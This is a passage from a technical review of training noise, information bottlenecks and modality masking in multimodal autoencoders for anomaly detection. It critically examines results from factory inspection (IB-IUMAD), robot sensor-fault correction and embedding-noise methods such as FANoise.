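Mutual information is hard to compute for large sets of features, so the method instead minimises the divergence between two predictions of the label, one from $F$ and one from $G$. If the predictions agree, $G$ has lost no label information, but the predictions also agree if $G$ is an exact copy of $F$.

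For example, suppose $F$ identifies one of ten equally common products, which takes 3.3 bits, and also holds 5 bits about the background. The loss is zero whether $G$ keeps all 8.3 bits or only the 3.3 bits that identify the product. The loss therefore penalises removing label information but does not encourage removing background information. *Dynamic Multimodal Information Bottleneck for Multimodality Classification* (2023) uses the same divergence and more accurately calls it a sufficiency loss.

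That earlier method also trains both predictions on the true label. The total loss published by Long and colleagues has no such label terms for the fused features, which may be an omission in the write-up. Without them, the divergence would also be zero if both predictions ignored their input. If the fusion module does discard information, the dropout and linear layers are a more likely cause than the bottleneck loss.

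$Y$ is almost certainly the product type, although Long and colleagues call it only the ground-truth label. The training images contain no defects, so a defect label would be the same for every image. The classifier's stated purpose is to separate products, and IUF's classifier explicitly uses product types.

With this label, even the full bottleneck would not protect information about defects. A cracked bagel is still a bagel, so the crack carries no information about $Y$ and counts as redundant. The same is true of the crust's normal texture. A residual detector works better if $G$ loses the crack but worse if $G$ loses the crust, and only the reconstruction term requires the network to rebuild the crust accurately enough for a crack to stand out.

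If brackets usually lie on a green belt and hinges on a grey one, belt colour helps to predict the type of product, so both the classifiers and the bottleneck loss push the network to keep it. This shortcut correlation is with the product's type rather than its condition. If the factory then moves the hinges to the green belt, the network might reconstruct them partly as brackets and raise false alarms.

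The label also becomes less informative once the network starts adding products one at a time. Each later step contains one product and no old data, so $Y$ is constant and both $I(F;Y)$ and $I(G;Y)$ are zero within that step. A classifier can reduce its loss by always predicting the new product. The network can still benefit from the separation it learned among the first six products, but the new data don't show how the new product differs from the old ones.

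### Injecting backgrounds from other products

Before building IB-IUMAD, Long and colleagues tested how irrelevant patterns affect forgetting. They trained IUF on colour alone and on depth alone, and a modified version on both together. Each network learned six MVTec 3D-AD products, then four more one at a time. During training, the researchers added backgrounds from other products to represent spurious features and "Berlin noise" (evidently a slip for Perlin noise, a smooth computer-generated pattern) to represent redundant ones, each at several strengths. They ran the experiment with four random seeds, training for 1,000 passes through the data on the first six products and 800 on each later one.

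With a single modality, the noise lowered accuracy and increased forgetting, and adding the foreign backgrounds made both worse. Performance deteriorated more with two modalities, and in some cases collapsed. Long and colleagues attribute this to fusion, which gives the network more ways to pick up irrelevant features. This is plausible, but if both inputs were disturbed, the two-modality model also received more disturbance in total. Disturbing only one of its inputs would help distinguish these explanations.

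On undisturbed images, IUF also forgets more with colour and depth (15.1 points) than with colour alone (12.5 points). But its final AUROC is still slightly higher with both, at 75.1% against 73.9%. When it learns all ten products together, it reaches 88.7% with both and 87.1% with colour alone. Part of the extra forgetting may therefore occur because the two-modality model had a higher AUROC to begin with.

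The experiment tests whether a network can cope with clutter from other products, and the clutter clearly harms its performance. This is useful to know in a factory where backgrounds change, but the experiment does not test whether the network has learned a shortcut correlation. The training images contain no defects, so no background can be correlated with defects there. The injected backgrounds are therefore not spurious features in the sense that the green belt is.

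Long and colleagues also report that adding bottleneck regularisation reduced the harm from these disturbances. Of their results, this comes closest to showing that a known irrelevant feature lost influence. However, the fusion module that contains the bottleneck also improves accuracy on undisturbed images, so a higher score with injected backgrounds is not enough to show this. The backgrounds would also have to cause a smaller drop in accuracy, measured separately from the drop caused by the Perlin noise.

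### Accuracy and forgetting on the two datasets

*InCLAD* (2026) reports that few studies apply continual learning directly to anomaly detection, and that this work is only beginning to go beyond colour images. The main comparison therefore has only two competitors, IUF and CDAD, both from work on colour images. CDAD, a diffusion model from *One-for-More* (2025), corrupts its training images by pasting in patches and blending the edges. The table gives image-level AUROC for colour and depth together, with forgetting for the hardest setting.

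| Dataset and training | IUF | CDAD | IB-IUMAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec 3D-AD, all ten products at once | 88.7% | 79.1% | 91.0% |
| MVTec 3D-AD, nine, then one | 84.2% | 75.1% | 87.5% |
| MVTec 3D-AD, six, then four together | 79.2% | 70.1% | 82.4% |
| MVTec 3D-AD, six, then four singly | 75.1% | 69.5% | 78.6% |
| Forgetting in that setting, in points | 15.1 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| Eyecandies, all ten products at once | 78.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |
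| Eyecandies, six, then four singly | 65.8% | 68.2% | 69.4% |
| Forgetting in that setting, in points | 12.5 | 9.2 | 7.7 |

IB-IUMAD has the highest AUROC in every row. In the hardest setting on MVTec 3D-AD, it beats IUF by 3.5 points and forgets 5.8 points less. CDAD forgets slightly less than IB-IUMAD in that setting but is much less accurate from the start.

Low forgetting alone doesn't show that a detector works well, because one that performs poorly from the start has little performance to lose. When IB-IUMAD is trained only on Eyecandies depth maps, with the last four products added one at a time, forgetting is only 2.6 points, but the final AUROC is 53.3%, barely above chance.

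Most of IB-IUMAD's lead over IUF does not depend on learning products in steps. IB-IUMAD is 2.3 points ahead even when both systems learn all ten MVTec 3D-AD products together and so have no earlier products to forget. It may simply be better at detecting defects in colour and depth images, with some additional protection against forgetting.

All the systems are much less accurate when they learn products in turn. IB-IUMAD scores 12.4 points lower in the hardest setting than when it learns all ten products at once. Training a separate model for each product is more accurate still. M3DM, which does this, reaches 94.5% on MVTec 3D-AD, 3.5 points above IB-IUMAD's best result. But IB-IUMAD processes images 41 times as fast as M3DM and needs about a forty-fourth of the memory, so many factories would probably accept its lower accuracy.

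### Where the improvement comes from

Long and colleagues removed the Mamba decoder and the fusion module separately and together. These are the results on MVTec 3D-AD.

| Version | AUROC, six then four singly | Forgetting, in points | AUROC, all ten at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither module | 75.3% | 12.7 | 86.7% |
| Mamba decoder only | 76.0% | 11.0 | 88.8% |
| Fusion module only | 76.9% | 10.2 | 89.2% |
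| Both modules | 78.6% | 9.3 | 91.0% |

In the hardest setting, the two modules together raise AUROC by 3.3 points and reduce forgetting by 3.4. The paper's text gives these gains as 2.5 and 1.9, but those figures match the table's column for four products added together.

The modules raise AUROC by 4.3 points when the network learns all ten products at once. If they mainly prevented old products from interfering with new ones, we would expect the larger gain in the hardest setting. The drop in forgetting suggests some protection against interference, but the AUROC gains suggest a general improvement in reconstruction. The table does not report the variation between runs, so small differences, such as the 0.7-point gain from the Mamba decoder alone, may be due to chance.

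The ablation also cannot separate the bottleneck's effect from that of the rest of the fusion module, which includes cross-attention, extra layers and dropout. In another experiment, with all ten products learned at once, AUROC is 91.0% with cross-attention, 89.8% if the module adds the features together, and 86.7% with a gated linear layer. Changing the fusion method can therefore shift AUROC by 4.3 points, as much as both modules contribute together. A cleaner test would keep the architecture and remove only the divergence term from the loss.

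Every version uses feature jitter, so the ablation does not measure its effect. The earlier results for random feature noise suggest that jitter probably improves detection by preventing copying. Its effect on forgetting is harder to predict, because the linear calculation implies that noise can make forgetting worse. Jitter might account for much of IB-IUMAD's accuracy, or the two modules might partly be repairing damage that jitter causes.

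### Background information and useful signal

The injected backgrounds are useful for testing removal because the researchers knew what they were. In the main experiments, nobody identified a spurious feature in the images, so higher accuracy cannot show that one was removed. Long and colleagues also did not measure how much background information remains in $G$. One could do so with the injected backgrounds by training a small classifier to predict from $G$ which product each background came from, and comparing its accuracy with and without the bottleneck.

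Because the Eyecandies images are computer-generated, researchers could also test the belt's influence by rendering the same normal sweets on a different belt and counting the extra false alarms. Running this test on all four versions in the ablation would show whether either module reduces that influence.

The gap between IB-IUMAD and IUF varies widely by product, and each system leads on some products. When both learn all ten MVTec 3D-AD products at once from colour and depth, IB-IUMAD scores 100% on potatoes, compared with 74.2% for IUF, but only 69.4% on foam, compared with 89.7%. Excluding potatoes would put IUF ahead by 0.3 points on average. Excluding both potatoes and foam would leave IB-IUMAD ahead by 2.2 points, close to its overall lead.

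The potato results fit the idea that fusion can bring in harmful features. Adding depth to colour lowers IUF's score from 93.1% to 74.2% but raises IB-IUMAD's from 90.4% to 100%. On foam, however, IB-IUMAD scores 82.2% from depth alone, 68.4% from colour alone, and only 69.4% from both. The depth maps evidently contain information about the defects that the combined system does not use. The colour-only reconstruction target may be part of the reason.

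## Robot cameras and sensors: the case against denoising before detection

In brain scans and factory inspection, noise helped because the detector scored the residual. If a detector uses only the representation, training with noise might hide the anomaly. *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (Altinses and Schwung, 2026) makes this argument for industrial robots, whose cameras and motion sensors can fail while the robot is working. Altinses and Schwung train their autoencoder on clean data and use separate modules to handle faults. Their system finds most faults and raises almost no false alarms. However, they did not compare it with a version that uses a denoising encoder, so their results support the argument only indirectly.

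### An encoder that hides the fault

A robot must detect a bad sensor reading and, ideally, replace it with a plausible one so that work can continue. A denoising autoencoder suits the replacement step because it learns to give the same output for a clean reading and a corrupted copy. If the encoder removes the corruption, both readings get nearly the same representation. A sensor fault is itself a corruption, so a faulty reading also gets a normal-looking representation, and a detector that uses only the representation cannot identify the fault.

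A residual score would not suffer in the same way. Suppose a fault adds $n$ to a reading $x$, the encoder ignores it completely, so that $f(x+n) = f(x)$, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ perfectly. The residual is then

$$(x + n) - g(f(x+n)) = n$$

When an autoencoder removes a fault completely, the residual contains the whole fault and the representation contains none of it. If the network instead copies its input, the representation retains the fault and the residual is zero. Copying therefore makes a residual detector fail, but it suits a latent detector, which needs an encoder that preserves anomalies.

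The case against denoising assumes that the detector should find the corruption itself. This is true of sensor faults but not of every anomaly. *RobustA* (2025) presents a system that looks for anomalous events in videos whose sound or picture may be corrupted. An encoder that ignores the corruption would help there.

### Clean training, then a detector and a corrector

Altinses and Schwung train their system in four steps:

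1. Train an encoder and decoder for each modality on clean data.
2. Freeze their weights.
3. Inject artificial faults, such as blocked parts of the camera image, leaving at least one modality clean.
4. Train a detector to recognise faults from the representation, and a corrector to turn the representation of a faulty reading into that of the clean one.

In use, readings that the detector classifies as clean bypass the corrector. The others pass through it before the robot's control software uses them.

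The corrector belongs to a "compute block" $C$, which also joins the representations of the modalities. Let $z_c$ be the block's output for a clean reading and $z_f$ its output for the faulty copy. The second stage uses two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; m - \lVert z_c - z_f \rVert)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z_c - z_f \rVert^2\right]$$

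The contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ pushes clean and faulty outputs apart until their distance reaches the margin $m$. The similarity loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$ pulls them together.

The margin requires a minimum sensitivity. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. A fault $n$ can therefore move the output by at most $L \lVert n \rVert$, and reaching the margin requires

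$$m \le \lVert z_c - z_f \rVert \le L \lVert n \rVert, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L \ge \frac{m}{\lVert n \rVert}$$

A fault of size 0.1 can reach a margin of 0.5 only if the network's Lipschitz constant is at least 5. If denoising lowers the constant below 5, such a fault cannot reach the margin.

As published, the two losses act on the same distance $d$, with weights $\lambda_{\text{con}}$ for the contrastive loss and $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ for the similarity loss. Below the margin $m$, their weighted sum $\lambda_{\text{con}}(m - d) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}d^2$ is smallest at $d = \lambda_{\text{con}} / (2\lambda_{\text{sim}})$. The main experiments use weights of 0.1 and 1, which gives a distance of 0.05, a tenth of the margin. Altinses and Schwung describe the contrastive loss as acting before the correction, which would avoid the conflict between the losses. But the encoder is frozen by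 then, so no loss can change the distance between its outputs. The contrastive loss must act on trainable layers after the encoder, perhaps those of the detector, but the equations do not show which.

Altinses and Schwung also recommend convolutional encoders. A dense layer connects every input to every output, so a fault in one reading spreads over the whole representation, whereas a convolutional layer confines it to a few outputs. They claim in Theorem 3.5 that each affected output then changes more than it would in a dense layer, even if the weights in both layers have the same variance. This is backwards, because a dense output adds up the effects of all faulty inputs, while a convolutional output adds up only the effects of those within its window.

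The conclusion holds if the weights start with a smaller variance in layers where each output has more inputs, as is usual. With 256 inputs and a window of 5, a single fault of size 1 then produces an average squared change of 1/256, or 0.004, in each dense output and 1/5, or 0.2, in each of five convolutional outputs. Altinses and Schwung found that faults spread across nearly all of a dense encoder's representation but stayed in separate blocks in a convolutional encoder's. However, the dense encoder processed sensor readings and the convolutional one processed images, so the architecture was not the only difference.

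### Results on simulated robots

The experiments use three simulated datasets that pair 256 × 256 pixel camera images with motion signals. One comes from the physics simulator MuJoCo, and the other two represent welding stations, one with one robot and one with two. The table gives the combined camera and sensor error on test data after correction, in units of 0.01, with the reported spread.

| Dataset | Altinses and Schwung | Best competitor | Reduction |
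|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 0.523 ± 0.042 | 0.835 ± 0.019 | 37% |
| One welding robot | 0.575 ± 0.088 | 0.673 ± 0.478 | 15% |
| Two welding robots | 0.855 ± 0.152 | 0.945 ± 0.143 | 10% |

The improvement on MuJoCo is clear, but on the welding stations it is small compared with the spread. With two robots, the new system has the lowest sensor error, but its camera error is 0.078, while the best competing model on images has an error of 0.020. All six competing models come from earlier papers by Altinses, Schwung and their collaborators, so the results don't show how the system compares with other groups' work.

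The detector has a macro F1 of 0.933, the average of its F1 scores for clean readings, sensor faults and camera faults. Its recall is 0.839 for sensor faults and 0.860 for camera faults, so it misses about one fault in seven. It classifies nearly all the missed faults as clean, which suggests they are too faint to stand out from normal variation. It raises false alarms on 0.1% of clean readings. The paper reports no detection scores for competing methods.

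The detector also trained on artificial faults made by the same procedure as the test faults. Bauer and Müller argue that such training can be enough if the artificial anomalies capture the essential features of real ones. Testing the detector on a type of fault left out of training would show how far this holds here.

Altinses and Schwung present a two-dimensional plot as evidence of successful correction. The corrected representations overlap the clean ones in the plot, but the two could still differ in ways that a small classifier, as in the removal test, would find.

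The corrector's estimated Lipschitz constant is also puzzling, at about 0.01 compared with more than 2 for the detector. A corrector that shrank every difference to a hundredth of its size would also shrink the difference between two normal arm positions, and the frozen decoder would rebuild almost the same scene for both. The corrector's reported value therefore probably describes something narrower than the whole correction.

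### What denoising does to an encoder

To support clean pretraining, Altinses and Schwung cite their Theorem 3.7, which they take to show that denoising forces an encoder to become less sensitive. For a network $f$ and a disturbance $\delta$, the theorem states

$$\lVert f(x + \delta) - f(x) \rVert \le L \lVert \delta \rVert + \tfrac{1}{2} L_J \lVert \delta \rVert^2$$

Here $L$ is the network's sensitivity at $x$, and $L_J$ limits how quickly that sensitivity changes between inputs. The inequality gives an upper bound on how much a network with fixed weights can respond. It does not describe how training changes those weights, so it cannot show that denoising lowers $L$. The actual response may also be far below the bound, so raising the bound does not guarantee that a fault becomes detectable.

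The penalty on sensitivity from the linear case is a better argument, and there are also direct measurements of sensitivity. In *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011) trained autoencoders with one layer of 1,000 hidden units and measured the average size of the encoder's Jacobian before any training with labels. The table gives this average in units of 0.0001.

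| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 in greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 17.5 | 4.49 |
| Weight decay | 5.00 | 3.49 |
| Masking noise | 7.87 | 0.49 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Contractive penalty on the encoder | 0.73 | 0.24 |

Gaussian noise made the encoder about 20 times less sensitive on MNIST and 9 times less sensitive on CIFAR-10. This supports Altinses and Schwung's premise better than their own theorem does. But the effect depends on the type of noise, and on MNIST masking reduced sensitivity less than weight decay did. The Gaussian-noise encoder still kept the information it needed to recognise digits. After further training with labels, the classifier that started from it had an error rate of 1.18%, compared with 1.78% for the classifier that started from the plain encoder.

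Unlike the robot system, these small networks reused the encoder's weights in the decoder, so the encoder could not shrink everything while the decoder magnified it again. In a network with a separate decoder, the encoder could preserve a fault and the decoder could then remove it, because the denoising penalty applies to the two together.

Average sensitivity also isn't enough to predict whether a detector will work. Detection depends on how far a fault moves the representation compared with how much the representation varies across normal readings. If denoising shrank both by a factor of 20, detection would not change. But more detailed measurements by Rifai and colleagues suggest that the denoising encoders kept more of their sensitivity in a few directions than in the rest. As in the linear case, they stay sensitive in the directions in which the training data vary, and a fault is likely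 to push a reading in some other direction.

### When a latent score loses and a residual score gains

The linear case shows how uneven shrinking affects each score. Suppose normal arm movement has variance 9 along one direction of the readings. Along a second direction, normal readings have variance 0.25 and a fault adds 1. With noise of variance 1, the network multiplies readings by 0.9 along the first direction and by 0.2 along the second. Assume the encoder does all of this shrinking. The table uses squared distance from the average as the latent score and squared length as the residual score.

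| Score | Average for normal readings | Added by the fault | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent, trained without noise | 9.25 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Latent, trained with noise | 7.30 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| Latent with directions rescaled, with or without noise | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Residual, trained without noise | 0 | 0 | – |
| Residual, trained with noise | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2.6 |

In this example, noise makes the simple latent score about 20 times less sensitive to the fault, while the residual score goes from useless to good. But a latent score that divides each direction by its normal spread works equally well with and without noise, so the noise hasn't removed the fault from the representation.

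A fault becomes undetectable from the representation only if the encoder maps faulty and clean readings to the same point. A linear encoder with a bottleneck can do this by dropping the fault's direction, but equal noise does not change which directions it drops, so training on clean data would lose the same fault. A nonlinear encoder could also learn to recognise a blocked patch in a camera image and fill it in from the motion signals, so that its representation matches that of the unblocked image. Training on faults with clean targets would encourage this, and Altinses and Schwung's advice makes most sense in that case.

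Training on clean data does not guarantee that every fault survives compression, either. *A Latent Space Correlation-Aware Autoencoder for Anomaly Detection in Skewed Data* (2023) notes that compression can lose useful information. The robot's camera encoder compresses nearly 200,000 pixel values into a few hundred numbers, and its training does not reward preserving faults.

### Trading detection against correction

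Altinses and Schwung varied the weights of the separation and similarity losses to measure the trade-off between detection and correction. Detection accuracy was 98% when most of the weight was on separation. It fell to 84.5% when most of the weight was on similarity, though the correction loss then reached its minimum of 0.0051. Equal weights gave an accuracy above 91%.

This is good evidence that the two tasks compete in their system. It doesn't show that denoising damages an encoder, because the encoder is frozen throughout the second stage and is equally sensitive at every setting. The competition must arise in the layers after it. If the detector had its own layers after the encoder, the weight on correction would have no obvious way to affect it. An engineer could avoid the trade-off by giving the two tasks separate layers, or by using a clean-trained encoder for detection and a separate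 denoising autoencoder for correction, though this would take more computation.

The main detection result is also hard to reconcile with the weighting experiment. The main setup weights similarity ten times as heavily as separation. At about that ratio, the experiment's F1 is below 0.80, compared with 0.933 in the main results. The main correction error on MuJoCo, 0.00523, does fit the experiment's results at the end of the range that favours similarity. A different dataset might explain the gap in F1, but the paper does not name the dataset behind its detection scores. Otherwise, the best detection and correction scores may come from different settings, in which case a factory could not expect both from one system.

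A separate experiment removed the Lipschitz controls, which limit sensitivity in the corrector and increase it in layers meant for detection. The combined correction error rose from 0.523 to 0.645, still below the best competitor's 0.835 on MuJoCo. So the controls help with correction, but the system keeps most of its lead without them. The paper reports no detection scores for this experiment, although the controls are also meant to help detection.

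### Experiments that come close

No published study appears to have trained the same autoencoder with and without noise and compared both scores on each version. The closest is *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification* by Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), who treated images of one class as normal and images of other classes as anomalies. They trained encoders in several ways, then fitted a one-class classifier to each encoder's representations. This kind of classifier learns the region that normal examples occupy.

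The denoising encoder's average AUROC over five datasets was 80.4%. Contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to tell images apart despite random changes to them, reached 86.9%, and an encoder trained to recognise rotated images reached 88.2%. The denoising encoder was close to chance on cats and dogs (57.3%), but it did well on clothing (about 94%), so denoising does not rule out a good latent score. However, Sohn and colleagues did not test the same encoder without noise or compute a residual score, and detecting a cat among dogs is very different from detecting a sensor fault.

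*A Joint Representation Learning and Feature Modeling Approach for One-class Recognition* (2021) compares the two scores on one autoencoder, without varying the noise. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 63.6% for the latent score and 62.6% for the residual score. Adding a network that pushed the representation towards a Gaussian distribution raised the latent score's AUROC to 68.6% but the residual score's to only 63.4%. A change in training can therefore affect one score much more than the other. Sohn and colleagues' denoising encoder reached about 83% on the same dataset, but the networks differ too much to attribute the gap to noise.

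*OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) also uses both scores, on handwritten digits with corruption added at test time. The anomaly is the wrong digit, so the corruption is a nuisance, as in *RobustA*. In *Hunting for "Oddballs" with Machine Learning* (2026), every detection method worked better on an autoencoder's representation of exoplanet spectra than on the spectra themselves. This shows that compression can help a detector, but the comparison was with the raw input rather than a residual.

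### The missing comparison

A proper test would train one autoencoder design in four ways: on clean readings, on clean readings with weight decay, on readings with Gaussian noise, and on readings with injected faults. All four versions would be trained to reconstruct the clean reading, using the same data, training schedule and representation size.

The researchers would then freeze each encoder and compute four scores: the residual, the plain distance between representations, the distance with each direction rescaled, and the output of a detector trained on injected faults. Residual scores can also miss anomalies, so they should not be the standard for judging the other scores. For example, *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) presents a constructed image that resembled none of the training digits, yet the autoencoder rebuilt it with very little error.

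The test faults should range from faint to severe and include types absent from every network's training data. The test should also include harmless changes, such as new lighting or an unusual but valid arm position, because a clean-trained encoder may react to these as strongly as to a fault. The false alarm rate of 0.1% may not hold for such changes, since it was measured on clean readings much like those in training.

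*A quantum-inspired spiking variational autoencoder for robust anomaly detection at the LHC* (2026) measures how strongly each detector's score responds to a small disturbance, on a scale that allows comparison between models. This control helps distinguish a detector that follows the signal despite the noise from one that barely responds to anything.

If noise lowered only the plain-distance score, the representation would still contain the fault, and rescaling would recover it. If it lowered all three latent scores while the residual score improved, Altinses and Schwung would probably be right that the encoder had discarded the fault. If no latent score fell, there would be no need to avoid denoising before detection. The encoder seems most likely to discard faults that resemble its training noise, because it was trained to ignore that noise.

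## Joint representations: masking a modality and perturbing embeddings

When a robot's camera fails, its motion sensors may still show where the arm is. A network can learn to use this overlap between modalities if it is trained with masking, which hides a whole modality that the network must rebuild from the others. Another kind of noise leaves the inputs intact and perturbs the embedding, the list of numbers a network uses to represent an image, a text or both together. Either method can make a network more accurate or more tolerant of damaged inputs, but neither singles out a spurious feature that appears in every modality.

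### The bimodal autoencoder

In *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2011), Ngiam, Khosla and colleagues used recordings of people speaking, with sound as one modality and video of the lips as the other. In a simple joint network, most hidden units responded to only one modality, because nothing in the training objective rewarded connections between the two. The researchers therefore adapted the denoising autoencoder, training the network to reconstruct both modalities every time, even though a third of the examples had the sound set to zero and another third had the video set to zero.

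They then trained a linear classifier to recognise spoken digits from the representation. In the noisy test, the added noise was as strong as the speech.

| Features | Clean sound | Noisy sound |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 95.8% | 75.8% |
| Video only | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| Bimodal autoencoder | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| Bimodal autoencoder plus sound-only features | 94.4% | 82.2% |

The bimodal representation did 5.8 points worse than sound alone on clean recordings, and its lead on noisy ones was within the reported spread. Adding the sound-only features back recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the joint representation had dropped some detail found only in the sound that the classifier needed.

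The representation still kept some detail specific to each modality. When the classifier was trained on the sound of the digits and tested on video, its accuracy was 30.7%, against 10% for guessing. A fully shared representation would have done much better. This detail survives because the network is trained to rebuild the visible modality as well as the hidden one, which requires information specific to each.

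Ngiam and colleagues named no spurious feature, and they did not train the same bimodal autoencoder without blanking. Their closest control changed the reconstruction target. A network given only video recognised digits 7.7 percentage points less accurately when it was not trained to reconstruct the audio.

### What a hidden modality removes

Suppose a network is given only the colour image of a bracket and has to predict only its depth map. Paint colour does not help, so a network with limited capacity discards it. It also discards a shallow scratch that leaves no trace in the depth map. *To Align or Not to Align* (2025) reports a similar problem when training pulls the representations of two modalities together. Where the information for the task was mostly private to one modality, accuracy fell steadily as the pull grew stronger.

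Removing spurious features works best when the two modalities share only the relevant features. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a version of this for joint-embedding networks. When two observations share only the underlying scene, training doesn't reward the network for encoding viewpoint or lighting, whereas two crops of one photograph share both. In the linear case, though, the modalities also share a spurious feature, because the raised green conveyor belt is part of the scene and appears in both.

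Van Assel, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *When to Align, When to Predict*, calculated when such a feature wins. Their linear model compares predicting one modality from the other with aligning the two representations. Let a useful feature have shared variance $u$, plus private noise of variance $g$ in each modality. Let a spurious feature have variance $b$ in each modality and correlation $\nu$ between them. The encoder keeps the features with the highest scores:

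| Method | Score of the useful feature | Score of the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | $u/\sqrt{u+g}$ | $\nu\sqrt{b}$ |
| Alignment | $u/(u+g)$ | $\nu$ |

Suppose $u = g = 1$ and $b = 9$. A background that appears in only one modality has a correlation of $\nu = 0$, and both methods rank it last. Prediction scores the useful feature at 0.71 and the belt at $3\nu$, so it ranks the belt higher once $\nu$ exceeds 0.24. Alignment ranks the belt higher only when $\nu$ exceeds 0.5, because it ignores how much the belt varies. If the belt produces much the same signal in both sensors, $\nu$ is near 1 and both methods rank the belt above the useful feature.

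Van Assel and colleagues add that prediction can reach a lower reconstruction error than alignment while keeping the wrong features. Their model covers predicting one whole modality from another, so it does not apply directly to networks that mask patches of both.

### Modality dropout in current networks

Many current masked autoencoders hide both patches and whole modalities in the same training run. *MultiMAE for Brain MRIs* (Erdur and Beischl, 2025) hides about 75% of all patches but spreads the hidden patches unevenly among the MRI sequences, so a whole sequence can be hidden. *CM-MAE* (2026), which pairs camera images with wireless signals, combines masked patches with modality dropout (randomly removing a whole input) so that the decoder cannot rely on both inputs being present.

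*MSNN-LINet* (Clinger, 2026) measures the effect of modality dropout on a classifier that identifies indoor scenes from colour and depth images. The classifier has separate streams for colour and depth, and a third stream that combines them at every layer. The table gives accuracy averaged over 19 kinds of scene.

| Dropout in training | Both inputs | Colour only | Depth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 15.0% | 14.4% |
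| Constant, 48% | 43.2% | 32.9% | 33.7% |
| Delayed, then up to 48% | 43.8% | 33.7% | 36.5% |
| Rising gradually to 48% | 45.2% | 33.7% | 35.7% |
| Rising gradually to 80% | 44.1% | 35.1% | 37.3% |

Dropout more than doubled accuracy when one input was missing, bringing it close to that of networks trained on colour alone (36.0%) or depth alone (37.4%). With both inputs present, the best schedule gained 1.7 points over no dropout. Constant dropout scored 0.3 points lower than no dropout, although Clinger writes that every schedule improved on it. On a second dataset, the gradual schedule gained 0.7 points. Clinger tuned the networks with and without dropout separately, which is fair to both but means that dropout was not the only difference between them.

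These results show that dropout reduces dependence on a single input stream. *The More, the Merrier* (2025) calls this dependence a "modality shortcut", which is different from both a shortcut correlation and a copying shortcut. According to the paper, masking features before fusion can help when the modalities are redundant, but may hurt when the task needs all the information in each one.

Modality dropout could even strengthen a shortcut correlation. If a shallow scratch appears only in the colour image, the belt's height is the best remaining clue to the label whenever training blanks that image. Training therefore rewards the depth stream for using the belt. Clinger did not identify a spurious feature, so the experiment cannot show whether this happens.

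The gain in accuracy can be too small to detect. In *When More Modalities Hurt*, Zafar, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2026) classified engine faults from 885 truck service records. Accuracy was 65.3% with the technicians' written complaints alone, 67.9% with the trucks' fault codes added, and 68.8% with modality dropout as well. Dropout accounted for only 0.9 points of the 3.5-point gain, and even the whole gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

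Hiding a modality helps anomaly detection because the network cannot copy an input it does not receive. If it predicts the depth map from colour alone, a dent that leaves no trace in the colour image stays in the residual, but so does all normal variation in depth that colour cannot predict. The amount of such variation can depend on which modality is predicted from the other. In *Physical Cross-Modal Masked Autoencoding for Seismic-to-Well Representation Learning* (2026), removing the seismic data raised the error in reconstructing well measurements by 9.73%, while removing the well data raised the seismic error by only 0.65%.

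A neural network can also learn how modalities relate without any blanking. Ikeda, Ishibashi and colleagues (2018), in *Anomaly Detection and Interpretation using Multimodal Autoencoder and Sparse Optimization*, trained an ordinary multimodal autoencoder on traffic counts and system logs from computer networks. Because a fault in one reading can raise the residuals of all the readings, they locate the fault by searching for a small set of changes that would make the input look normal.

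### Scaling noise to the embeddings

*FANoise* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the embeddings of vision-language models, which process images and text together. It adapts the noise to how strongly the embeddings vary in each direction. FANoise has no decoder, so it is not an autoencoder, but it is relevant here because the balance between variance and noise determined which features a network kept in the linear case.

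The model turns a query, such as a photograph with a question, into an embedding $q_l$, and the matching answer into an embedding $k_l$, both scaled to length 1. A contrastive loss called InfoNCE trains it to pick the right answer from the $N$ answers in a batch:

$$L = -\sum_{l=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(q_l \cdot k_l/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp(q_l \cdot k_i/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$, here 0.02, sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar answers. FANoise adds three steps during training:

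1. Collect the embeddings of a batch in a matrix $E$ and compute its singular value decomposition, $E = U\Sigma V^\top$. Each column of $V$ is a direction, and its singular value $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly the embeddings extend along it.
2. Draw Gaussian noise for each direction and multiply it by $\sqrt{\sigma_i}$, divided by the average of these square roots.
3. Convert the noise back to the original coordinates, multiply it by $0.1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the embedding, and add it to $E$.

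Adding equal noise to every direction would obscure the weak ones first. In the linear example, with variances of 9 for the background and 0.25 for the useful feature, equal noise of variance 1 gives signal shares of 90% and 20%. If the noise's standard deviation grows with $\sqrt{\sigma_i}$, its variances are 3 and 0.5, and the shares become 75% and 33%. If it grows with $\sigma_i$, both shares are 50%. Adaptive noise preserves weak features better, whether they are useful or spurious.

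Li and colleagues tested the three scalings on MMEB, a benchmark of 36 datasets for classification, retrieval, answering questions about images and locating objects. The score is the percentage of queries for which the model ranks a correct answer first. These results are for Qwen2-VL-2B, which has about two billion parameters.

| Noise in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.06 |
| Equal in all directions | 60.93 |
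| Proportional to $\sigma_i$ | 60.69 |
| Proportional to $\sqrt{\sigma_i}$ | 61.08 |

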